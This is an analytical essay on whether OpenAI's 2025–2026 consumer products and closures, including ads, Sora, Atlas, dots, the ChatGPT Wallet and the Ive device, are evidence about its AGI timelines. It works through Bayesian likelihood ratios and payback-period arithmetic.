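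When OpenAI shut down Sora, it also wound down a deal with Disney, which had agreed to license characters such as Mickey Mouse for use in Sora and to take a $1 billion stake in OpenAI. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Discontinues Support for Sora, Winds Down Disney Deal* (2026) reports that the arrangement consisted of stock warrants (rights to buy shares later) with no cash licensing fee. Losing the deal probably hurt OpenAI less than it would have if the company had been short of investors. Field (2026), in *OpenAI shuts down Sora video generator*, notes that OpenAI raised another $10 billion that same week, bringing the funding round to more than $120 billion.

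Besides the compute problem, OpenAI faced copyright trouble and complaints from celebrity estates, because users copied other people's characters and made deepfakes of public figures. Some people inside the company also worried that low-quality videos would damage the brand. We can't tell how much each reason mattered, and a company preparing to sell shares to the public would rather talk about focus than lawsuits.

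### "Side quests" and the shortage of compute

The week before the closure, Fidji Simo told employees that the company was "orienting aggressively" toward high-productivity uses, according to Axios' *OpenAI pivots from consumer hype to business reality*, which cites CNBC. She said it would pause all "side quests" and concentrate on coding and business users. PYMNTS's *OpenAI Shelving Side Projects to Focus on Key Business* relays a similar account from the Journal, which places her remarks at an all-hands meeting.

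Anthropic was the main reason for the urgency. Its coding tools had won over software developers, and OpenAI was trying to catch up with a rival product, Codex. The journalist Alex Heath (2026) describes OpenAI as winding down "side bets" to move resources into coding agents, because it had come to think these agents could do far more than write code.

So the critics were right that OpenAI's compute is scarce and that a consumer product can take compute the company wants for other work. In October 2025, Altman defended Sora by saying that almost all of OpenAI's research effort was going into AGI. That may have been true of its researchers, but within six months the company was closing the app, partly to free up chips. Sora's dollar cost therefore understates what OpenAI gave up to run it, since the same chips could have run coding agents for paying businesses.

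The critics' argument also implies that a lab that believes in AGI will favor work closer to AGI when its compute runs short. OpenAI did this when it gave up the video app and put more resources into agents, which most people in the field regard as closer to AGI than a video feed. That fits less well with the critics' view that OpenAI was turning to entertainment because it no longer expected much from its models.

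I would be wrong to read this as proof of a short timeline, though.

The reported motive was competition. Businesses pay well for coding tools, and Anthropic was taking those customers. A company that expected AGI in 2045 would also have had good reason to respond.

The analyst Benedict Evans (2026) reads OpenAI's 2025 launches differently. He lists two app platforms, a browser, a social video app, the work with Ive, medical research and advertising, and calls them all experiments in search of something more durable than "a commodity model". He means that if several companies sell equally good models, none can charge much, so OpenAI needed some other advantage.

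Evans's view is closer to the critics' than it first appears, because it implies that OpenAI's leaders doubted that better models alone would keep the company ahead. But they could have doubted that and still expected AGI soon, if they also expected Google and Anthropic to reach it at about the same time.

OpenAI did not give up side projects altogether after Simo told staff to avoid distractions. It kept testing ads, which Axios thinks it did to impress investors. On April 2, about two weeks after her instruction, Simo announced that OpenAI was buying TBPN, a talk show. She went on medical leave the next day, according to Axios' *OpenAI reshuffles as top execs step back for health reasons* (2026).

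### Atlas and the adult mode

OpenAI released Atlas, a web browser with ChatGPT built in, in October 2025. It could carry out tasks on websites for the user but ran only on Macs. OpenAI had promised versions for Windows, iPhone and Android but never delivered them (BGR, *OpenAI Has Already Discontinued Its Controversial ChatGPT Atlas Browser*, 2026).

On July 9, 2026, OpenAI said it would retire its Atlas browser a month later. James Sun, speaking for the browser team, gave reasons that sound like ordinary product lessons. He said that getting people to change browsers had proved harder than adding features to the ones they already used, and that building a whole browser did not make use of OpenAI's strengths, its models and agents.

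Many of Atlas's features survived in the ChatGPT desktop app, which gained a built-in browser that can log into accounts and download files. The app also gained a second browser that runs on OpenAI's servers, where agents can work unattended. Stan (2026), in *OpenAI is shutting down its ChatGPT Atlas browser*, describes the shutdown as consolidation, with OpenAI cutting side projects to catch up with Anthropic. Bonifacic (2026), in *OpenAI's browser isn't dead, it just moved to the ChatGPT app*, argues that the company changed its strategy but never gave up on browsing. The two accounts are compatible. The Journal had reported in March that OpenAI planned to merge the browser, Codex and ChatGPT into a single app, so the company had probably been planning to end Atlas for months.

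Atlas is a poor example of a distraction from AGI for the same reason. OpenAI wanted agents that could use the web, and Atlas was one attempt to make that possible. OpenAI dropped Atlas when it found a cheaper way to provide the same capability.

Bonifacic quotes a list that includes the adult mode, the version of ChatGPT for erotica that Newport had cited, among OpenAI's dead projects, but one list is thin evidence that the company has dropped the idea for good. An adult mode would probably have taken little work to build, since ChatGPT can already write such text and OpenAI would mainly have had to change its rules and check users' ages. The legal and reputational risks would have been the bigger problem. Parents were already suing OpenAI, accusing it of failing to protect teenagers.

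### Shopping comes back

In the autumn of 2026 OpenAI returned to handling purchases, this time through "dots", personal assistants inside ChatGPT that work in the background and can act before the user asks. OpenAI opened them to subscribers on its $20 Plus plan worldwide on December 2, after first offering them on more expensive plans. In one example from OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT*, a dot notices that a television the user bought a few weeks ago is now $300 cheaper, checks the store's price-match policy, and files for a refund once the user approves.

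Dots pay with ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI introduced on November 13 with American Express, Mastercard and Visa. The user reviews the items, the total and the chosen card, and approves the purchase with a face or fingerprint scan. The card network then issues a token that stands in for the card number, and the dot pays with it. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) says that agents never see the card details. At first, only US subscribers to the expensive Pro plan could use the Wallet.

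OpenAI had changed the design in a way that addresses the problem with Instant Checkout, which required each seller to connect to OpenAI's protocol before anyone could buy from it in a chat. With the Wallet, a dot can pay on a shop's ordinary website, and the shop keeps its own checkout. This is less work for the seller but harder for the AI, which has to navigate a site designed for people.

Shopping through AI agents also needs the seller's consent. Some retailers and service providers ban AI agents from their platforms (Steele, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*). OpenAI has published guidance to help businesses avoid blocking agents by accident, but it can't do much about those that block them on purpose.

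OpenAI told CNBC that it would not take a cut of purchases made through the Wallet at first, according to CoinGape's *OpenAI Launches ChatGPT Wallet To Enable Payments With AI Agents 'Dots'*. It expects users to let the agent decide more over time, by setting instructions in advance and approving some purchases before the agent makes them.

New tools also let businesses manage how they appear in ChatGPT through the Business Hub and, as Search Engine Roundtable reports, create a Business Agent, a chatbot that answers customers' questions. Customers reach it through the company's profile or a labeled ad. A dot, which can act as an AI buyer, cannot yet buy from a Business Agent.

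Digiday's *OpenAI hasn’t ruled out ads in ‘dots’, its always-on AI assistant* reports that, according to a company spokesperson, OpenAI was concentrating on the "organic experience" before considering ads in dots, and does not use information from a person's dot to target ads. Debra Aho Williamson, an independent analyst, told Digiday she was fairly confident that ads aimed at AI agents would start to appear in 2027 and beyond. Such ads would try to persuade the assistant, and the user might never see them.

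In the same weeks, OpenAI removed its assurance about partnerships from its shopping help page. In a smaller edit, which AdExchanger also noticed, OpenAI replaced its promise of links to sites where the user could "learn more or purchase" with a promise only to show "available ways to purchase".

OpenAI may have removed the assurance because it was no longer true, a more innocent explanation than the one AdExchanger suspected. Large retailers now send their catalogs and promotions straight to ChatGPT, so OpenAI's partnerships affect what it can show, even if nobody pays for a better position. Either way, OpenAI is now more careful about what it promises shoppers than it was in September 2025, when it called its results "organic and unsponsored" and said it ranked them "purely on relevance".

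OpenAI returned to handling purchases a little over eight months after it removed Instant Checkout, which is good evidence that it has a lasting interest in consumers. It could have left payments to the retailers, but it came back with a new design, three card networks and an assistant that it hopes people will use every day.

This supports the critics only to a limited extent. OpenAI built the Wallet for agents in Codex and its workplace product as well as for dots, so the consumer business now depends on the same agents that Simo told staff to concentrate on. An assistant that can manage errands across the whole web would be a step toward AI that does most mental work, so this is harder to call a diversion from AGI than Sora was.

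### The device

The hardware project doesn't fit the pattern of products launched and dropped quickly. In July 2025 OpenAI completed its purchase of io, a hardware startup founded by Jony Ive, Apple's former head of design. Ive and his design firm, LoveFrom, remain independent but work on OpenAI's products.

OpenAI at first aimed to ship a device by the end of 2026. In February 2026 it told a court, in a trademark case brought by the audio startup iyO, that it would not ship one to customers before the end of February 2027. It had not yet made any packaging or marketing materials, according to MacRumors' *OpenAI's Jony Ive-Designed Device Delayed to 2027* (2026). Ten days later The Information reported that the first product would be a smart speaker with a camera, which would learn about its users and their surroundings. OpenAI was also working on a smart lamp and considering glasses, according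 to the report, which MacRumors' *Jony Ive's First OpenAI Device Will Be Smart Speaker With Camera* (2026) summarizes.

Apple then sued OpenAI over trade secrets. In July, Bloomberg reported that OpenAI still planned to unveil its first device in 2026 and release it in 2027 (Mendes, 2026, *OpenAI hardware timeline unchanged after Apple lawsuit*). In October, OpenAI alleged in court that a former employee had passed sensitive information about an unreleased product to Apple. In late November, outsiders still did not know what the device would look like or do.

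People disagree about why OpenAI wants its own device. Tony Fadell, who led the creation of the iPod at Apple, thinks OpenAI needs information about the user's surroundings that Apple's privacy rules prevent it from collecting. On this view, OpenAI has to build its own microphones, cameras and location sensors, perhaps in a pendant, a pen or a speaker.

Altman rejects that explanation. According to GSMinfo's Ukrainian-language article *«Батько iPod» пояснив, навіщо OpenAI разом із Джоні Айвом створює гаджет*, he says AI needs a fundamentally different kind of device, because today's computers do a lot of work to draw screens for people, and an AI agent then has to read the screen to get data it could have received directly. Fadell's account and Altman's could both be true, and neither depends on when AGI arrives.

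OpenAI has committed to the device for longer than to its other projects. At least nineteen months will pass between the purchase of io and the first sale, more than three times as long as the Sora app was available before OpenAI decided to close it. The device will then have to sell for some time to earn back what it cost, which the next section examines. OpenAI also kept the project going through Simo's cuts and Apple's lawsuit. Of all these projects, the device best supports the critics, because OpenAI had to decide in 2025 that a new gadget would still be worth selling in 2027 and later.

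OpenAI's commitment to devices may be about to grow. ChannelNews' *Claims Open AI Looking To Sell 30M Jony Ive Designed Smartphones* describes supply-chain reports that OpenAI plans a phone, with Foxconn as the manufacturer and shipments of 30 million units over two years. ChannelNews says these claims are unconfirmed. If they are right, OpenAI is preparing to sell tens of millions of phones in the same years that people with short timelines expect AGI to arrive.

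## How much should a product launch change an estimate of what a lab expects?

OpenAI can show a ChatGPT user an ad this month, while a phone takes years to design and sell, so a phone should be stronger evidence of what the company expects of the late 2020s. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in light of evidence, can measure how much stronger. It uses the likelihood ratio, which is the probability that a lab would launch the product if it expected AGI soon, divided by the probability that it would launch it otherwise. A ratio of 1 means the launch is not evidence either way, and a ratio close to 0 means it is strong evidence that the lab does not expect AGI soon.

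### How far ads move the estimate

Suppose someone who has not heard about ChatGPT's ads thinks there is a 30% chance that OpenAI expects AGI within three years. Suppose also that a lab with this expectation has a 60% chance of selling ads, and a lab without it has an 80% chance. Out of a thousand companies in OpenAI's position, 300 would expect AGI soon, and 180 of those would sell ads. Of the other 700, 560 would sell ads. So 180 of the 740 companies that sell ads, or about 24%, would expect AGI soon. Learning about the ads should therefore lower this person's estimate by about six points.

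Critics would say that 0.6 is far too high. If a lab expecting AGI soon would sell ads with a probability of only 0.2, then 60 of the 300 do so, and the estimate falls to 60 in 620, or about 10%. The table shows how the estimate changes with this probability, keeping the starting estimate at 30% and the chance that other labs would sell ads at 0.8.

| Chance that a lab expecting AGI soon would sell ads | Likelihood ratio | Revised estimate |
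|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0% |
| 0.2 | 0.25 | about 10% |
| 0.6 | 0.75 | about 24% |
| 0.8 | 1 | 30% |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | about 33% |

Nobody has measured these probabilities, and nobody could with only a handful of frontier labs in the world. But the arithmetic shows where people disagree. Few would dispute the 0.8 by much, because a company with a billion users who don't pay normally ends up selling ads. Changing it to anything between 0.7 and 1 would only move the 24% to between 27% and 20%. Newport seems to have something like the top row in mind. The bottom row would be right if a lab in a hurry needed the money more than a patient one.

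The starting estimate matters too. A person who began at 80%, perhaps because they trust Altman, would end at 75% with the milder ratio and at 50% with the harsher one. Two people can therefore agree on how strong the ads are as evidence and still disagree about how likely it is that OpenAI expects AGI soon.

Anyone who lowers their estimate that a lab expects AGI soon when it sells ads also has to raise that estimate when a lab refuses to sell them. Suppose 300 of 1,000 companies expect AGI soon, and the probability of selling ads is 0.6 for those companies and 0.8 for the others. Then 120 of the first group and 140 of the second sell no ads, so a company without ads has a 46% chance of expecting AGI soon, up from 30%. With the critics' harsher figure, the chance is 63%. Anyone who finds these increases absurd, and thinks refusing to sell ads is weak evidence of what a lab expects, should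 also treat selling them as weak evidence.

Critics usually point to a whole list of products, but the ratios for those products can be multiplied together only if each launch is independent evidence. In that case, five products at 0.75 each would take the estimate from 30% to about 9%. But once we know that OpenAI is looking for consumer revenue, a checkout button or a video app is much less surprising whatever the company thinks about AGI, so its ratio moves toward 1. A fair count would also include the closures. If a lab expecting AGI soon would have shut Sora with probability 0.7, and a lab not expecting it with probability 0.6, then the shutdown raises the estimate from 24% back up to 27%.

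### When a project pays before AGI arrives

One way to judge whether a lab with a short timeline would sell ads is to ask whether they would be worth selling if the lab cared only about profit and the profit stopped on the day AGI arrived. Both assumptions are crude and favor the critics.

Let h be the probability that AGI arrives in a given year if it has not arrived before. Suppose the project earns the same profit every year until AGI arrives, and let V be the project's expected value in years of profit.

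1. The project earns its first year's profit only if AGI stays away that year, which has probability 1 − h.
2. If AGI does stay away, the company begins year 2 in exactly the position in which it began year 1, with a project worth V still ahead of it.
3. So V = (1 − h)(1 + V).
4. Solving for V gives V = (1 − h)/h.

If h is 0.3, AGI is more likely than not to arrive within about two years, and the project is worth 2.3 years of profit. If h is 0.05, the median arrival is 13 to 14 years away, and the project is worth 19 years of profit.

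A project that earns nothing until year 4 makes money only if AGI does not arrive in the first three years, so its value is V × (1 − h)³. That is 0.8 years of profit on the short timeline and 16 on the long one. The delay removes about two-thirds of the project's value on the short timeline but only a small share on the long one.

| Project | Value at 30% a year | Value at 5% a year | Cost | Worth doing? |
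|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earns from year 1 | 2.3 | 19 | 1 | On both timelines |
| Earns from year 4 | 0.8 | 16 | 5 | Only on the long timeline |

(Values and costs are in years of the project's own profit.)

A 30% annual chance is roughly what some lab leaders claim to believe. Amodei told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in February 2026 that he was at least 95% sure of getting what he calls a "country of geniuses in a data center" within ten years. He also had a hunch, which he put at about 50/50, that it would take one to three years. An annual chance of 26% fits both figures fairly well, since it implies a 95% chance within ten years, 45% within two and 59% within three.

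The formula also gives the yearly chance of AGI at which each project breaks even. A project that costs one year's profit and earns at once is worth doing unless that chance reaches 50%, which is more than even Amodei's hunch implies. The slow project, which costs five years' profit, breaks even at about 12% a year, which means a 32% chance of AGI within three years and a median of five to six years. On these assumptions, a company could fund the slow project and honestly say that AGI might well come within three years, but not that it probably would.

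Ads look much more like the quick project. OpenAI has not published what its ad system cost to build, but the pilot reached $100 million in annualized revenue about six weeks after it started. A company that expected AGI in two years would have had good reason to launch ads, so 0.6 looks low, if anything, and 0.2 is hard to defend.

The hardware device is closer to the slow project. It will not go on sale before the end of February 2027, so its first full year on the market will be the third year after OpenAI bought Ive's startup, at the earliest. Profit that starts in year 3 is worth 1.1 years' profit at 30% and 17 years' profit at 5%. A company with short timelines should therefore build the device only if it expects to earn back the whole cost in little more than a year of sales, which would be remarkable for a new gadget.

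Most companies with long timelines don't build gadgets, but only the ratio of the two probabilities matters. If one in ten labs that expect AGI soon would build a device, and four in ten of the others would, the ratio is 0.25, the same as with 0.2 and 0.8, and the estimate again falls to 10%.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula ignores interest and growth. At a discount rate of 10%, the project that earns from year 1 is worth 1.8 years of profit on the short timeline and 6.3 on the long one. The slow project is worth only 4.1 even on the long timeline, so it isn't worth doing if it costs five years of profit. Growth makes projects worth more. If profit rose 30% a year until AGI arrived, the quick project would be worth 7.8 times its first year's profit before discounting, even with a 30% chance of AGI every year. Ads have grown much faster than that so far, though no business does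 so for long.

The assumption that profit ends with AGI is more doubtful, because AGI might take some time to change the economy. According to Fortune (2026), Amodei said in the same interview that he was confident of reaching the technical milestone soon but less certain when the economic returns would follow. He thought a lag of one or two years was plausible and could imagine as many as five, though he was skeptical of that. He was talking about how long his own industry's revenue would take to reach the trillions, but if AI labor spreads that slowly, people will presumably keep shopping in the meantime, and advertisers will keep paying to reach them.

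If the business lasts three years after AGI arrives, the project that earns from year 1 is worth 5.3 years of profit on the short timeline, up from 2.3. The project that earns from year 4 is worth 2.3, well below its cost of five years of profit. Even if the business lasts five years after AGI, that project is worth only 4.3. So slow diffusion weakens the evidence from a long project but does not remove it.

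Patel doesn't believe in the lag. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, an essay he published two months before the interview, he calls it an excuse for models that cannot yet do the work. Borrowing an example from the researcher Steven Byrnes, he argues that skilled immigrants fit into a new economy quickly. He also argues that an AI really like a person on a server would be easier to bring into a company than a human employee, since it could read all of the company's files in minutes. If he is right, the formula's abrupt ending is closer to the truth, and a device that first sells in 2027 is harder to reconcile with a short timeline.

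AGI could also make a consumer business more valuable. Some company will own the product people use to talk to AGI, and one with a billion users and a device in their homes would start with an advantage. Altman's claim that AI needs a different kind of computer fits this view, in which the device is preparation for AGI and a short timeline is a reason to build it faster. But the same argument could be used to justify almost any product, since almost any product could be more valuable once a much better AI runs it. The argument is most convincing for products that would come too late if the company waited, which may include hardware because it takes years to develop, but not ad formats.

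A project's dollar cost probably understates what the lab gives up for it, as it did with Sora. Suppose a lab values being first to AGI at a thousand years of ad profit, a modest figure given what lab leaders say about AGI. A project that lowered its chance of being first by a tenth of a percentage point would then lose it the equivalent of another year of ad profit, which is most of what the quick project earns on a short timeline after its costs. But if the project's revenue bought enough compute to raise that chance by a tenth of a point, the lab would gain the same amount. The more a lab values being first, the less the ad profit itself matters, and the more it matters whether ads slow down or speed up research. Outsiders can't detect a change of a tenth of a percentage point, and OpenAI probably can't either.

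Companies also give up some expected profit to avoid bankruptcy. When Patel asked Amodei why he did not buy far more compute if he expected AGI so soon, Amodei answered that data centers have to be ordered a year or two ahead. If Anthropic bought a trillion dollars' worth for 2027 and its revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save it from bankruptcy. The same caution can justify a business that the formula would rule out. If AGI has a 30% chance of arriving each year, there is a 34% chance that it has not arrived after three years and a 17% chance after five. A company that would not survive those years on its present income has reason to start such a business as insurance.

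Some labs also have commitments that can conflict with profit. Quiroz-Gutierrez reports in *Anthropic was supposed to be a ‘safe’ alternative to OpenAI* (2026) that Amodei left OpenAI partly because he thought it gave too little attention to safety, and that his own company now struggles to balance its founding mission with commercial pressure. A lab might refuse ads on principle, whatever its timeline. That possibility lowers the probability of selling ads both for labs that expect AGI soon and for labs that don't. If it lowers both in proportion, the ratio for a lab that sells ads stays the same, but the ratio for a lab that refuses them moves closer to 1, because the lab may simply dislike ads.

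### Job changes, training data and interest rates

People were inferring AGI timelines from behavior before OpenAI had any ads. In July 2025, when Meta was hiring people away from OpenAI with very large offers, Romero (2025) argued in *I'm Losing All Trust in the AI Industry* that researchers would not leave a lab that was close to AGI unless all the labs were about to reach it together, which he thought unlikely. He concluded that the researchers' "revealed timelines" were much longer than their stated ones. He allowed that they might not be lying, and might never have compared what they said with what they did.

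The payback formula suggests a different reading. An engineer who expects AGI to make engineers unnecessary in two years, and who doesn't think the outcome depends on them personally, has two years left to earn a large salary and should take the offer. Someone who expects a thirty-year career can give more weight to colleagues and reputation. Romero thinks that affluent people wouldn't move for any pay rise if they believed in AGI, but that follows only if they care about being at the winning lab and think they are already there.

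Job changes continued as talk of AGI grew. Axios' *AI lab musical chairs hits Google the hardest* (2026) reports that Google DeepMind lost two prominent researchers in one week of June 2026. One was Noam Shazeer, who co-wrote the 2017 paper that introduced the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Google had paid more than $2 billion to bring in Shazeer and part of his startup's team, and he left for OpenAI. Axios says the competition for talent has intensified as many developers believe that AGI is on the horizon. If Romero replied that developers only say they believe this, neither switching nor staying would change his mind about their statements, and job changes would no longer test what they believe.

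Patel's December 2025 essay contains a better version of the argument, because it concerns the labs' main business. He points out that labs pay a supply chain of companies to build practice environments in which models learn tasks such as using a web browser or building a financial model in Excel. He argues that this work is pointless if models will soon learn on the job as people do, and that if they won't, AGI isn't imminent.

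Patel considers two replies. The first is that the labs need the training to produce an automated AI researcher, which will then solve the remaining problems. He answers that an AI researcher doesn't need to know how to make PowerPoint slides. The second is that teaching a skill once, during training, is more efficient than teaching it separately for every customer. He accepts this for common tools such as browsers, but says most jobs depend on skills particular to one company or lab, which this sort of training can't supply.

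His inference is stronger than Newport's, because it concerns the people who train OpenAI's models, who could be doing other research instead. But it has the same problem with quick payback. A lab that trains a model to use Excel can sell it this year. If the training costs less than a year of the extra revenue, a lab should do it even if it expects AGI in a year. The evidence is better for the narrower claim that labs don't expect on-the-job learning within months. Patel himself expects AGI "in the next decade or two", by a demanding definition under which it could automate 95% of knowledge work.

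Patel also asked why Anthropic had told investors it planned to become profitable in 2028, the very year it might have a country of geniuses to invest in. Amodei replied that in his industry profit mostly reflects a mistake. A lab that underestimates demand has too little compute left for research and makes a profit, while one that overestimates demand makes a loss. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on LessWrong, notes that labs' revenue forecasts have consistently been too low. Its guess is that the labs keep them low on purpose, to be sure of beating them and because most people would not believe the real numbers. If that is right, OpenAI's target of $100 billion in ad revenue by 2030 may reflect what investors will believe more than what its leaders expect.

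In *AGI and the EMH* (January 2023), the economists Chow, Halperin and Mazlish applied the same kind of inference to the whole market. They argued that short timelines would push up real interest rates (interest rates minus inflation). People who expect AGI to make them rich or kill them have less reason to save, and when people save less, borrowers have to pay more. Real rates on loans of 30 to 50 years were low, so the economists concluded that the market either expected no transformative AI for decades or was badly wrong.

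Interest rates are appealing as evidence because hopes and fears about AGI push them in the same direction. Share prices are harder to read, since AGI could make a company's profits soar or wipe the company out, and Chow, Halperin and Mazlish advise against relying on them in their appendix, *Against using stock prices to forecast AI timelines*. One reader of the appendix doubted interest rates too, arguing that a trader can profit from spotting a mispriced share, but nobody pays an analyst to find out whether the chance of the world ending is 1% or 10%, so nothing forces long-term rates to reflect the answer.

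The people who choose a lab's products know more about AI than bond traders do, and they have a great deal at stake. But unlike with bond traders, there is no settled theory of what they would do if they expected AGI. Several obvious responses, such as hurrying, hedging or raising money, would lead them to launch more products.

Investors' doubts can also change what a lab does. *Finance and AI Timelines*, a post from April 2025, responds to *AI 2027*, a widely read scenario in which OpenAI's valuation reaches a trillion dollars within about a year on only $26 billion of revenue. The post argues that Wall Street was implicitly forecasting a different future and that this forecast would influence events. A lab that expects AGI soon but borrows from investors who don't will have to show them some revenue from ordinary products.

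### Popst's "fallacy"

Matheus Popst's LessWrong post from early 2026, *If the Superintelligence were near fallacy*, opens with a list of things he expects people to say, beginning with "If the Superintelligence were near, OpenAI wouldn't be selling ads". Other items are that OpenAI wouldn't take referral fees on shopping or buy the startup io, that its employees wouldn't be selling their shares, that Anthropic wouldn't be advertising jobs for software developers, and that Google wouldn't rent its chips to Anthropic. Popst thinks these are bad ways for the public to decide whether to take AI seriously, and he gives several reasons why a lab might do all these things while expecting superintelligence soon.

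Popst's main reason concerns investors, who he says look at revenue, which lags far behind what the models can do. Investors would not believe a lab that said it would ask a superintelligence for a hundred new drugs and patent them, so the lab has to say that it will take a cut of online sales. It must then deliver, because if it promises ads and has none a year later, investors will doubt that it can carry out its plans. A lab can't do without investors because, by his account, the cost of the best models rises tenfold every two years, and a lab that lived on its own revenue would lose to one willing to run at a loss.

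He also thinks labs are hedging against two disappointments. The first is that AI might turn out to be a normal technology, in which case OpenAI would regret having left the consumer market to Google. He thinks this hedge is cheap, since it takes a couple of hundred engineers and an executive, paid in shares. The second is that superintelligence might arrive but earn little, because rivals soon offer something nearly as good. He estimates that Chinese models are about six months behind the best models and do-it-yourself AI about eighteen, and thinks it more likely than not that in 2028 he will be using an older open model instead of paying for the newest one. One commenter doubted this, because the leading labs will sell cheap models too. Another thought that an AI able to do five years of a competent person's work would end civilization as we know it, so nobody would still care about its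 market share.

Last, he says that the labs distrust one another so much that they will do whatever it takes to be first. He traces the founding of most of them to this kind of distrust. Anthropic's founders did not trust OpenAI, and Elon Musk helped start OpenAI because he did not trust Google.

Popst is right that many of the signs on the list are nearly worthless as evidence. Employees sell shares to buy houses, and Google rents out chips because Anthropic pays for them. He also points out that some skeptics count everything as evidence for their side. When OpenAI hires people, they say that AI must not work, and when it cuts costs, they say that it must be running out of money. But likelihood ratios imply that if hiring lowers the estimate, not hiring has to raise it.

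But "fallacy" is too strong. Popst shows that a lab expecting superintelligence could sell ads. The ads would be irrelevant only if such a lab were just as likely to sell them as any other, and he doesn't show that. Someone who accepts his whole account might still put the probability of selling ads at 0.6 for a lab that expects superintelligence and 0.8 for one that doesn't, which would lower the estimate from 30% to 24%. Popst has good reason to object to people who treat such a small change as decisive.

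The hedging argument also partly supports the critics, because a company insures itself against AI being a normal technology when it thinks that might happen. Popst adds that OpenAI made many of these decisions over the previous eighteen months, when the path to superintelligence was much less clear. That may excuse the purchase of io, but it implies that OpenAI was less sure of AGI in 2025 than its public statements suggested. It also doesn't cover the company's decisions later in 2026 to take ads to dozens more countries and go back into payments.

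His two claims about the prize are also in tension. If superintelligence may turn out to be a commodity, a consumer business is sensible insurance. If the first company to build it takes the whole prize and any expense is worth it, then spending a couple of hundred engineers and a lot of an executive's time on consumer products looks hard to justify, unless the products help to win the race. Paying the engineers in shares is expensive too, because a company that expects superintelligence in two years should see its own shares as about the most valuable thing it could give away.

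Popst argues that lab leaders tell investors less than they believe about AGI because the truth sounds mad, but a critic could argue that they tell investors more than they believe because the promise of AGI brings in money. Either account gives a listener less reason to trust what the leaders say about AGI, since both describe people who fit their forecasts to an audience. Popst offers no documents that would show which account is right, and says in a footnote that much of the post lacks sources and comes from reading between the lines.

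His advice is to ignore Altman, look at the trend lines on a logarithmic chart, and try the best available AI every six months. Commenters answered that trends can break and that labs can game benchmarks. Both are fair warnings, but a test at least measures the model. A company's decision to run a dog food ad also depends on its finances, fears and rivalries, so the ad is weaker evidence about AGI.

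## Why might a lab that expects AGI soon still sell ads and consumer products?

When Sora launched, Altman told critics that such products help pay for compute. If he is right, ads could help OpenAI reach AGI sooner, and a lab trying to get there quickly would have more reason to sell them than one that is willing to wait. OpenAI has since shared enough of its plans with investors and suppliers that outsiders can estimate how much compute the ads could buy, and how soon.

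### Money for compute

OpenAI expects to spend about $856 billion on computing power and infrastructure from 2026 to 2030, according to a company presentation that the Financial Times reported on in September 2026. It expects revenue to rise from $36 billion in 2026 to $350 billion in 2030, for a total of $840 billion over the five years (CNA, *OpenAI forecasts cash burn near $280 billion by 2030, FT reports*, 2026). It also expects to spend $262 billion on everything else, so it would burn $278 billion in cash over the period (Tom's Hardware, *OpenAI projections point to a massive $278 billion cash burn through 2030*, 2026).

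OpenAI's compute plan has grown fast. In February the company told investors it was aiming for about $600 billion by 2030. The July presentation's figure of $856 billion is 43% higher, according to *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn* (Stan, 2026). Stan warns that part of the increase may be a matter of definition, because the earlier figure covered compute and the later one covered compute and infrastructure. Internal documents from February put the cost of training and running models at $665 billion, according to *OpenAI adds $111 billion to its cash burn forecast* (The Decoder, 2026), which cites The Information. The July figure is 29%, or $191 billion, higher than that.

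OpenAI's forecast of its cash burn has changed more. The yearly figures in the February documents add up to $179 billion for 2026 to 2030. The total was $305 billion by May and $278 billion in July. Stan explains that OpenAI's compute bill can rise while its own burn falls because partners finance much of the construction. The forecast for 2026 alone roughly tripled, from about $8 billion in early 2025 to $25 billion a year later.

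Spread evenly over five years, $856 billion is about $171 billion a year. Ads reached an annualized rate of $1 billion in August, which is 0.6% of that. The even spread slightly understates the ads' current share, since OpenAI spends less in the early years. In February it planned to spend $32 billion on training in 2026, and the research firm Sacra projects $14.1 billion for inference, the cost of running models for users. The $1 billion is about 2% of the two combined.

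OpenAI told investors to expect ad revenue of $11 billion in 2027, $25 billion in 2028, $53 billion in 2029 and $100 billion in 2030, as Sophia (2026) reports in *OpenAI projects $2.5bln in ad revenue this year, $100bln by 2030*. With the $2.5 billion forecast for 2026, that makes $191.5 billion over five years, roughly enough to cover what OpenAI added to its compute plan between February and July.

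Ads would have to bring in about $17 billion to pay for a tenth of an average year's compute, and OpenAI expects them to reach that in 2028. They could matter a year sooner to a lab that spent all its ad revenue on training. In February OpenAI planned to spend about $65 billion on training in 2027, twice as much as in 2026, and the $11 billion from ads would cover about a sixth of that. Without ads, the budget would be $54 billion, and a budget that doubles every year takes a little over three months to grow from $54 billion to $65 billion. So a lab that gave up ads and could not replace the money would reach each level of training spending about three months later.

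Three months is half the gap that Popst estimates between the best models and the Chinese ones, and a lab that cares above all about being first would want it. But it is close to the most that ads could do for a lab expecting AGI in 2027 or 2028. The three-month figure assumes that the ads cost nothing to run, no investor would supply the money instead, and OpenAI hits its target. TechSpot's *OpenAI's ambitious ad revenue goals look like AI-generated money, analysis says* (2026) reports that Emarketer's analysts strongly doubted the ad targets. Growth up to August suggested that ads would earn closer to $1 billion than $2.5 billion in 2026.

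About four-fifths of the forecast ad revenue comes in 2029 and 2030, when a lab with a short timeline expects AGI to have arrived. The payback formula from the previous section gives the revenue such a lab should expect to collect. The table multiplies each year's forecast by the probability that AGI has not arrived by the end of that year, for annual chances of arrival of 30% and 5%.

| Year | Forecast ad revenue | Expected before AGI, at 30% a year | Expected before AGI, at 5% a year |
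|---|---|---|---|
| 2026 | $2.5 billion | $1.8 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2027 | $11 billion | $5.4 billion | $9.9 billion |
| 2028 | $25 billion | $8.6 billion | $21 billion |
| 2029 | $53 billion | $13 billion | $43 billion |
| 2030 | $100 billion | $17 billion | $77 billion |
| Total | $191.5 billion | about $45 billion | about $154 billion |

The lab with the short timeline expects $45 billion, less than a third of what the other lab expects. Nearly two-thirds of that $45 billion still comes in 2029 and 2030, because the forecast roughly doubles each year while the chance that AGI hasn't arrived falls by only 30% a year. So OpenAI could work toward the 2030 target even if it thinks AGI will probably come first.

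Ad revenue that arrives in 2029 can't help build an AGI that arrives in 2027. It helps only if AGI is late, which has about a one-in-three chance on the short timeline, and then the lab would need the money badly. OpenAI expects the $122 billion it raised in March 2026 to run out by 2028. The late ad revenue is therefore mostly insurance, which fits a leader who thinks AGI is likely within three years but not one who is sure of it.

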